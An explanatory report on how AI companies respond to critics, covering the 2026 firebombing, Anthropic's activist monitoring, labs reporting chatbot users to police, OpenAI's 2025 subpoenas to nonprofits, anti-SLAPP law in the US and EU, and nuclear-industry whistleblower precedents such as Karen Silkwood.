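Some people in government and the industry blamed AI's critics. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers", a label for people who warn of AI catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* also quotes San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins, who asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

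The weakness of the argument that predicting extinction incites violence is that the heads of the labs have said much the same things as their critics, and to a larger audience than any protest group has. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

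Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed the protest groups, made a more careful case to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She accepted that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic warnings can still radicalise young, anxious followers. She may well be right about a few people, but a warning that AI is dangerous can be both frightening and correct, and a rule against frightening people would also silence a safety researcher who reports an alarming test result. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could push people towards violence.

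PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, condemned the attack. It said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". A moderator had at some point warned him that he could be removed for advocating violence, and PauseAI banned him after the attack.

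PauseAI has an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but its figures are specific, and investigators who obtain the messages could easily check them. Elmore added that the forum was separate from the channels her American group uses to organise.

Stop AI, whose founders left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in peaceful protests, gave a similar account. Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting. Stop AI also said it had removed Kirchner in 2025 after he allegedly assaulted another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April.

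Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members now felt anxious about being associated with the attack. This is limited evidence of a chilling effect on lawful protesters. Sizemore thought nonviolent organising mattered more than ever because it gave people an alternative to violence.

### Anthropic's security operation

In autumn 2026 the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw argued in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to watch activists. He said the company was taking a "pre-crime" approach, in which it tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime. The term comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Boguslaw chose the term, but an Anthropic security manager did speak of moving towards "proactive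 and predictive and preventative" work.

In July, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The newspaper reported that Anthropic had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

How strongly this suggests that the process works depends on how many people Anthropic was tracking, and nobody has published that number. If it was tracking 20 people, finding several of them in later incidents would be impressive. If it was tracking 5,000, the result would mean much less, and its files would include thousands of people who never did anything. Anthropic also chooses which incidents to report, and it may be quicker to report someone it already has a file on.

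Boguslaw's main example of protest monitoring is weaker than it first appears. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's trip to a large city the year before. Samdesk, which sells alerts about emerging risks, had told Anthropic of a planned protest. When the organisers moved it forward because of a permit problem, Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's notice, and the security team sent the executive by another route to a hotel service entrance.

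Ellison's quoted remarks do not show that the protest concerned Anthropic or AI, and he did not describe identifying any protester or reporting one to the police. The protest went ahead, and an executive used a different door. The technology journalist Brian Merchant mocked the company for building a surveillance system to help its executives avoid the public, but people have no right to meet a particular executive on the way into a hotel. The trip took place well before the attacks of April 2026, so Anthropic did not start watching protests because of those attacks.

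The job advert Boguslaw found is more troubling. Anthropic was looking for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The advert listed activism as a threat alongside terrorism, crime and foreign states targeting AI companies. The specialist would collect information on "specific threats, actors, and events" from public sources, which would include social media.

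The advert may mention activism only because demonstrations close roads and sometimes block doors, but taken literally it gives an analyst the job of investigating people for campaigning. Anthropic could have avoided this ambiguity by writing "threats of violence connected with protests", and it did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Activism is also a very broad category, which would include a picket line by the security guards who patrol the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shortly before Boguslaw's article appeared, those guards authorised a strike over pay, and Anthropic advised its staff to work from home.

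Executive protection has always involved acting before a crime happens. The man accused of the April attack was carrying the names and addresses of several AI executives, and Anthropic's security department would have been negligent not to look for others like him. "Pre-crime" is therefore a poor name for rerouting a car or keeping a file on someone who has repeatedly threatened an executive. It would be a fair description if Anthropic kept files on people because of their views or gave such files to the police. Boguslaw does not show that Anthropic has done either. He also does not accuse it of infiltrating or harassing critics, as security staff and contractors for eBay and some energy companies did.

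Comparisons between companies, as well as threats, drive this growth. Technology companies compare their executives' security with what competitors provide and consider providing the same, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. Protection can therefore spread to companies that face no greater danger than before, and so can the demand for information about protesters.

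Boguslaw also worries about a proposal to have the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He predicts that this would give labs more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as extremists. A company's list of activists would do the most damage if it shaped those agencies' decisions, because an FBI investigation is more serious for a campaigner than being refused entry to a company's building.

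### Reports to police about chatbot conversations

Labs also learn of threats from people's conversations with their models. The San Francisco Standard found that a man had told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police. It told them he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, but declined to show them his messages, citing its own policy. Police did not arrest him, prosecutors did not charge him, and he told the Standard he had only been messing around.

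Accounts differ on when Anthropic called the police. Common Dreams says "last year", which would be 2025. Boguslaw gives a date only for the Standard's article, which appeared the month before his own, and some people discussing the case online have put the call in August 2026. If Anthropic called in 2025, it was not reacting to the attacks of April 2026. A call in August 2026 would be consistent with the company having become quicker to contact the police after the attacks.

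Boguslaw criticises Anthropic for reporting a user over something he typed, but the man had named a target and claimed to have bought a weapon, and most security teams would have called the police. Anthropic's decision to withhold the messages from police is harder to defend. It protected the user's privacy, and police can ask a court to order a company to hand over records. Without the messages, though, officers had only the company's summary, which described a threat to "everyone at Anthropic", much broader than the one the man reportedly typed. If they had read the conversation, they might have concluded that he was joking, or that the threat was serious.

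OpenAI made the opposite decision about a ChatGPT user whom its automated review flagged in June 2025 for describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm and banned the account instead. In February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives, five children and a school employee in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI found her second account only after the attack.

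It is not known whether a report would have prevented the killings. Local police already knew her and had once taken guns from her home before returning them. OpenAI still changed its rules. It said that mental health and behavioural experts now help it with difficult cases, and that it can report a user even if they have not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. It told the Canadian government that it would have reported her under the new rules.

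A looser threshold for reporting users will catch more dangerous people and more harmless ones. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones wrote about the case. If OpenAI wrongly reported one user in a million, the police would receive more than 800 mistaken reports. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police often mishandle the reports. The law professor Eric Goldman told the Standard that companies face serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expected that pressure to grow as AI companies become more hated, and to push them to report people they know the police should not be targeting.

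A threat against a lab's own executive adds a conflict of interest, because the company that reads the conversation, judges how serious it is and describes it to the police also employs the supposed victim. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has reported a user merely for criticising it. But outsiders would have trouble finding out, since only the company and the user can normally see the conversation.

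### Telling a threat from an opinion

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether someone is likely to commit violence and deciding how to intervene. Practitioners usually work in teams that combine mental health and police expertise. They gather information from family, colleagues, schools and officials, because each usually knows only some of the relevant facts. A company reviewing chat logs has much less information, often only what the user has typed.

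Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who worked with the US Secret Service, published the best-known early study in 1999. They analysed 83 people who had attacked prominent public figures in the United States or come close to it. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that making a threat is different from posing one, and that investigators should look at behaviour such as acquiring weapons, studying a target's movements and travelling to where the target will be.

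J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed a list of eight warning behaviours in 2012. It includes "leakage" (telling a third party about an intention to do harm) and "pathway" behaviour (research, planning or preparation for an attack). Holding an extreme opinion is not on the list.

These criteria fit the accused firebomber well. The Week's *AI* reported that he had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. The post is close to leakage. His list of addresses, his journey from Texas and the kerosene would all count as preparation. An assessor would have learned almost nothing from his fear that AI will cause human extinction, since thousands of peaceful people share it, including some who run the companies he threatened.

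"Fixation" is harder to apply to activists. Meloy and colleagues use the term for a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, and a committed campaigner is preoccupied by definition. Assessors therefore ask whether the preoccupation is ruining the person's work and relationships, and whether it appears with other warning signs. Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and later went to jail for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. A court can punish him for trespassing, and a lab can reasonably tell its guards what he looks like. But neither the hunger strike nor the alleged violation makes him likely to attack anyone, and an analyst who classified him with terrorists would be seriously mistaken.

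Violent words can also be political exaggeration. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court considered a young man who told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted "to get in my sights" was President Lyndon Johnson. The court threw out his conviction because he had not made a true threat. The man who wrote to Claude reportedly used almost the same image, but he said he already owned the rifle, whereas Watts spoke conditionally to a crowd that laughed. The ruling restricts prosecutors but not companies, which may report lawful speech to the police.

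Context of this kind often comes from people who know the speaker. Moderators at PauseAI and Stop AI had each noticed something odd about Moreno-Gama months before the attack, but each group saw only a few messages. A threat assessment team could have connected those messages with his posts about killing executives if someone had contacted it. Volunteers have good reason not to contact such a team if they believe that a lab's analysts track activism alongside terrorism.

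## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, and anti-SLAPP law

A lab's security analysts can usually read only what a campaign group publishes, but the lab's lawyers can sometimes demand the group's private records. In US federal courts, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge, even to someone outside the lawsuit. In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas to seek the funding records and private messages of groups that had criticised it.

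OpenAI's subpoenas came out of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, from restructuring its business to give investors more. OpenAI countersued and accused him of harassment. In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to answer those claims, which partly concerned his press statements and social media posts (The Star, *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta*, 2025). Evidence that Musk had secretly paid campaigners to attack OpenAI would have helped the company prove its case.

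### Who received the subpoenas

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving a subpoena from OpenAI: Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Most had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Encode, which had three full-time employees, had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

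OpenAI subpoenaed some individuals as well as their organisations. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was travelling when a man from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations knocked at his door in Oklahoma on the evening of 19 August. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October.

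The best-known detail of the affair is that a deputy delivered the subpoena to Calvin at dinner, but this is weak evidence of intimidation and matters less than what OpenAI asked for. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's outside law firm had used its normal vendor and that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job. He also said that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

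### What OpenAI demanded

Kwon published the list of documents OpenAI wanted from Encode, apparently expecting it to settle the argument in the company's favour. thezvi reproduced all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or attempts to buy OpenAI, such as the offer Musk led in February 2025. These six fit the company's explanation reasonably well, though some were broad.

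The other three did not depend on any connection with Musk:

- the identity of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about how OpenAI is governed and how that might change
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI"

Johnston's subpoena also covered all his funders and everything he had about OpenAI's governance. He said this amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI staff. The published requests to Encode do not name those groups, but they covered every message on the subject, so complying would have meant handing over those conversations.

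This was the most dangerous part for former employees, because if Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of them had talked to him. His group had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's change from nonprofit laboratory to large business, based partly on confidential conversations with former employees. A year earlier OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. LASST reportedly had to search for material on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

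### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said Encode had been one of the first outside organisations to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. For a safety group to side with Musk, he wrote, "raises legitimate questions about what is going on." OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the campaign. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers ask for "all" documents as standard, then negotiate a narrower set. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, accused the groups of evading questions about their backers and suggested those backers might own shares in OpenAI's competitors.

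Some of this is fair. Companies do secretly fund campaign groups, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Lawyers also begin with broad requests that they expect to narrow.

The explanation works less well for most of the other groups. Encode had filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider advise the court on a legal question without joining the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said that the brief included information about who had funded it, and that the Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no brief at all. He argued that the groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not a detached observer, having worked with several of the groups, but anyone can check his account of the filings against the court record.

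Kwon answered that Midas and others had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised the same questions about coordination. That reasoning could justify a subpoena to almost anyone who objected to the restructuring. Many people in AI safety opposed it for their own reasons, and Page noted that all the groups he listed had also criticised Musk.

The evidence for suspecting Musk also seems to have been thin. OpenAI connected CANI with him partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Johnston said a public tax filing would have shown his group's income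 was under $75,000 the year before.

The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend because OpenAI was lobbying Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill while it asked a supposed ally of its court opponent for private messages on the same subject. OpenAI says it never opposed the bill and only offered comments to align it with other rules. On 11 August, the same month as the subpoenas, its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom to argue for that approach (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that the company wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin believed this could have exempted OpenAI from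 much of the law.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Lee called the subpoenas a scorched-earth tactic, which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought was "extremely hyperbolic". Kwon's defence makes it harder for the company to use Lee's theory as an excuse, because Kwon justified the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers for going too far.

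### What happened to the requests

No court appears to have ordered any of the nonprofits to hand over documents or ruled on whether OpenAI could ask for them. Encode's lawyers sent a written objection, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had since ended.

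Calvin and others pointed to a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI in the Musk case, but that criticism concerned OpenAI's discovery into Musk's attempt to buy the company. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other and from outsiders. The judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate the attempt, then said in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August the judge blocked further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer and Meta's part in it for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling did not decide anything about the nonprofits, but it suggests that they might well have won if OpenAI had pressed its demands.

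Meta had also received a subpoena and refused to comply, arguing that OpenAI should ask the people who actually made the offer (Rogelberg, 2025). A nonprofit with one employee made much the same objection, but Meta, worth more than a trillion dollars, could afford a long legal dispute.

The subpoenas burdened the small groups before any ruling. Encode found lawyers who worked free of charge, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also found a lawyer, but when he then tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. An insurer can refuse cover because it expects more legal bills, even if it doesn't think OpenAI was right.

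James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the groups' legal fees. He also found it "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links with Musk were.

The subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke about them. Encode kept campaigning for SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September, and Calvin published his account on 10 October. Calvin had kept quiet about the details until the bill passed to keep the story from becoming a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Johnston wrote that the tactic might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders remained uneasy about the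 company after it completed its restructuring that October.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was saying so at possible risk to his career. He compared the affair with the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, which he thought the company had handled well once it became public. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

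According to OpenAI, a jury found against Musk and the court upheld the verdict. OpenAI still accuses him of running a smear campaign through "intermediaries", but it has not published evidence that any of the seven nonprofits was one of them.

Suspicion about competitors came up again in early 2026, over two California ballot measures that would have created public watchdogs for AI companies. Their author, Alexander Oldham, had no experience of political campaigns. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he dropped both measures after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, and that he said OpenAI had pressured him to do so. He says he wrote the measures himself with legal help from chatbots. OpenAI had more reason to be curious here than with the Midas Project because Oldham did have a family connection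 to Anthropic, although a stepbrother's job does not prove that the company was involved.

### California's anti-SLAPP law

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit that burdens a critic with cost and fear. University of Denver professors George Pring and Penelope Canan coined the term in the 1980s after studying people whom companies and officials had sued for things like speaking at planning hearings. The plaintiffs lost most of these cases, but often only after the defendants had spent years and a great deal of money. An anti-SLAPP law lets a court dismiss such a suit early and often makes the plaintiff pay the critic's legal costs.

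California passed its anti-SLAPP law in 1992. If a lab sues a small nonprofit for libel over a report that the lab hid a failed safety test, the nonprofit normally has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike it. The judge then decides the motion in two steps.

The nonprofit must first show that the claim arises from protected activity. Protected activity includes statements to a legislature or court, statements about an issue that either is considering, and public speech on a matter of public interest. A report on AI safety would easily qualify. The nonprofit does not need to show that the lab meant to silence it, which would be hard to prove.

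The lab then has to show a probability of winning, which means it needs a legally sound claim and enough evidence that a jury could find in its favour if the jury believed that evidence. It doesn't have to convince the judge that it will probably win. A well-known company suing for libel would need evidence that the report was false, and that the nonprofit knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. If the lab cannot produce this evidence, the judge strikes out the claim.

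Discovery stops when the nonprofit files the motion, unless the judge finds good cause to allow a particular request, so the lab cannot use a weak lawsuit to read the nonprofit's emails. A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to recover legal fees from the plaintiff, and one who loses normally doesn't owe the plaintiff's fees unless the motion was frivolous or meant only to cause delay. Lawyers sometimes take a critic's case without charging the critic because they expect the plaintiff to pay them.

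Federal courts in California apply only part of the state's anti-SLAPP law. They use it against claims under state law but not federal law, and if the motion disputes the plaintiff's facts, they let the plaintiff gather evidence before they rule. In state court, a defendant who loses the motion can appeal immediately. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ended that right in the federal courts it covers.

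Companies, like their critics, can use anti-SLAPP law. If a nonprofit sued a lab over something the lab had told a legislature, the lab could file an anti-SLAPP motion.

### Why the law does not stop a subpoena

A judge can strike a "cause of action", meaning a legal claim against someone. OpenAI made no claim against Encode or the Midas Project, so there was no claim to strike. In 2008, a California appeals court held that a rabbi's request for subpoenas to identify anonymous bloggers was not a cause of action. The legislature then passed a narrow remedy, which makes the losing side pay when someone defeats certain subpoenas meant to unmask anonymous speakers online for a lawsuit in another state. It would not have helped the seven nonprofits, which were not anonymous and whose subpoenas came from a federal case.

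If OpenAI had sued Encode in a California state court over its campaigning, Encode could have stopped discovery by filing an anti-SLAPP motion, and might have recovered its legal fees. Because OpenAI only subpoenaed Encode's documents, Encode had neither protection.

People outside a lawsuit rely on the general rules of evidence-gathering instead. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, someone who receives a subpoena for documents can send a written objection, normally within 14 days, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed material unless the other side gets a court order. Encode objected this way. It is the cheapest defence available, but a volunteer who doesn't know about it may panic and send everything.

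The recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if the subpoena would impose an undue burden or expose privileged material. *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), filed in another case involving OpenAI, contains the usual arguments. Mann, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Anthropic, objected that he was not a party, that he had no unique information, and that the plaintiffs had not first sought the information from OpenAI. A judge could have applied the last argument to OpenAI's request for Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance, since OpenAI already has those records.

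A judge can require a document request to be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, even when both sides are large companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) applied that standard when OpenAI objected to giving Musk's companies documents they wanted.

The First Amendment gives campaign groups an additional defence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the civil rights organisation to reveal its members, because exposure would have deterred people from joining. The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to private lawsuits in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which concerned the internal messages of campaigners against same-sex marriage. If a group shows that disclosure would probably have a chilling effect, it can withhold such material unless the other side proves that the material is highly relevant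 and not reasonably available elsewhere. OpenAI's request for all of Encode's funders would probably have failed this test, though a request limited to money from Musk might have passed.

Judges can also make the sender of a subpoena cover some of the recipient's costs. When they order someone outside a lawsuit to comply with a subpoena, Rule 45 requires them to protect that person or group from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that $20,000 was clearly significant for a women's rights group that had searched its files for a lawsuit it wasn't part of. A lawyer who issues a subpoena without taking reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden may also have to pay the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. But when the sender drops its demand after an objection, as OpenAI seems to have done with Encode, the dispute doesn't reach a judge who could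 order payment.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content online, published reports saying that hate speech had flourished on Twitter after Musk bought it. X Corp., as Musk had renamed the company, sued CCDH in federal court in San Francisco in July 2023. It alleged that CCDH had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts with automated software, and had used a login to a commercial research tool that it had no right to use. It did not sue for libel. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

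The choice of claims matters because a lab might describe a critic's work in a similar way. A company that cannot easily show that a report is false can instead complain about how the critic obtained the information.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, less than eight months after X filed it. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. He noted that X was seeking damages because advertisers had left after reading the reports, a loss that a libel suit covers, but was avoiding the need to prove the reports false. He struck the state-law claims under the anti-SLAPP statute. That statute did not cover the claim under the federal computer-crime law, which he dismissed under the ordinary rules because X had not described the type of loss that law requires.

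X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending at the end of 2025. Breyer's reasoning would not protect a researcher who had broken into a lab's systems and damaged them, because the lab could seek the cost of repairs. It helps critics most when the company is really complaining that readers believed their criticism.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, a Texas company, built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and thousands of supporters tried to stop in 2016 and 2017. The company sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 under a law written to fight organised crime. A judge dismissed that case in February 2019. A week later, Energy Transfer sued again in a North Dakota state court, with claims including trespass, defamation and conspiracy.

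North Dakota has no anti-SLAPP law, so Greenpeace could not file an anti-SLAPP motion and the case went through years of discovery. In March 2025 a jury in Morton County ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million. Judge James Gion later cut the total to about $345 million, and confirmed the lower figure in February 2026. Greenpeace said it would ask for a new trial and, if that failed, appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

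The missing statute may not fully explain the different outcomes, because the cases were not alike. Energy Transfer accused Greenpeace of training and equipping people who trespassed and damaged property, which no anti-SLAPP law protects. Greenpeace said it played only a small part in a protest led by the tribe. The jury believed the company, so at least some of its claims would probably have survived an early motion in California too.

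The statute might have made the most difference to the Amsterdam-based Greenpeace International. The group says its only involvement was signing an open letter to the pipeline's banks, along with more than 500 other organisations. Under California's test, a judge would have had to ask at the start whether Energy Transfer had evidence for a claim based on that letter. In North Dakota, the case against Greenpeace International went to trial, and it lost.

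AI campaigners rely heavily on open letters. Johnston's letter about OpenAI's restructuring had more than 10,000 signatures, and OpenAI asked Encode for documents about any role Musk had in it.

### Gaps between American states

By the end of 2025, 38 states and the District of Columbia had anti-SLAPP laws, but the laws vary a great deal. In Maryland, a defendant has to show that the plaintiff sued in bad faith, while California doesn't require proof of motive. Virginia gives speakers immunity and lets judges award costs, but has no special procedure for ending a case early. About a dozen states have adopted a 2020 model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to share. Like California's law, it provides for an early motion to end the case, a pause in the proceedings and recovery of costs.

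There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, although members of Congress have introduced several bills. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court. The Ninth Circuit applies them in part, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided in 2019 that the Texas law does not apply.

A wealthy plaintiff can therefore gain a lot by choosing where to sue. Four months after suing CCDH, X sued another critic, Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, although Media Matters is based in Washington. Media Matters had reported that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. The judge let the case proceed and ordered Media Matters to disclose information about its donors. The Fifth Circuit put the order on hold in October 2024 because it thought the demand was disproportionate, but by then Media Matters had laid off staff. The San Francisco court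 had dismissed the CCDH case in March 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where a critic would have good protection against a suit under state law. But a lab that wanted to avoid California's rules might find a reason to sue where the critic lives.

### The European Union's directive

The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP law, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024. Campaigners call it Daphne's Law after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel cases when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive's requirements into their national laws, except for Denmark, which is not bound by it.

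The directive requires that courts be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant has to show that the claim has substance. A defendant can ask the court to make the claimant deposit money in advance to cover the costs of the case. If the court finds the proceedings abusive, it can order the claimant to pay the defendant's costs and impose penalties. "Manifestly unfounded" is a demanding standard for dismissal, so a weak but arguable claim may survive more easily than under California's test.

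The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. If a German company sues a German blogger in a German court over a purely local matter, Germany does not have to apply its protections, but it may. The European Commission has recommended that governments cover domestic cases too, which matters because most suits against local journalists are domestic.

Its protection against lawsuits from outside the EU is unusual. Member states must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment from an abusive suit against someone living in the EU, and the target can sue for damages at home. Greenpeace International tested this right in February 2025 by suing Energy Transfer in Amsterdam, and the company has asked North Dakota's courts to stop the Dutch case. If Greenpeace wins, an American lab that sued a European critic in Texas would have to consider the damages a court in the critic's country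 might award.

Governments have been slow to pass the national laws that the directive requires. Malta acted first, in 2024, but most other countries were still drafting or debating bills at the end of 2025, and many appear to have missed the deadline. The Commission can sue a late government in the EU's Court of Justice, but the case may take years. Until a country passes its law, a critic there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, because an unimplemented directive binds only the state. National judges must still interpret their existing laws in line with the directive where they can.

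The directive also does little about subpoenas, since it protects people who have been sued. Living abroad sometimes protects critics more. Page, who had campaigned with several of the groups, joked that OpenAI had not subpoenaed him because he lived in London. To get documents from someone there, an American company normally has to go through the British courts under the Hague Evidence Convention, and English judges tend to reject broad requests.

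## Nuclear power: retaliation, security rules and the regulator's response

Rules on subpoenas and abusive lawsuits mostly help outsiders. For employees, the closest precedent is the nuclear industry, where American companies, workers and regulators have argued for fifty years about how to guard a dangerous technology without frightening the people who operate it. Plants have armed guards, background checks and secrecy because a thief with enough plutonium could make a bomb and a saboteur could wreck a reactor's cooling. But the first people to notice a leaking tank or a false record are usually the operators, chemists and auditors who work inside the plants.

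The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. A commercial reactor needs a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can keep an unsafe reactor shut, a power no American agency has over a frontier lab. Inspectors can also usually find out whether a worried nuclear engineer was right, because people understand reactors far better than they understand AI models.

### Karen Silkwood at Kerr-McGee

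Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst and union representative at Kerr-McGee's plant in Oklahoma, which made plutonium fuel rods for a government test reactor. On 27 September 1974 she and other union representatives complained about conditions there to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. On 5, 6 and 7 November, checks found plutonium on her body, and a survey then found it in her apartment. On 13 November she died in a car crash on her way to meet a union official and a New York Times reporter.

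The highway patrol reported that the crash was an accident. The union alleged that another vehicle had pushed her off the road, that she was carrying evidence of safety hazards and falsified quality records, and that some of her papers disappeared after the crash. GAO (1975), the audit office of Congress, reviewed the federal investigations and left the question of the missing papers to the FBI.

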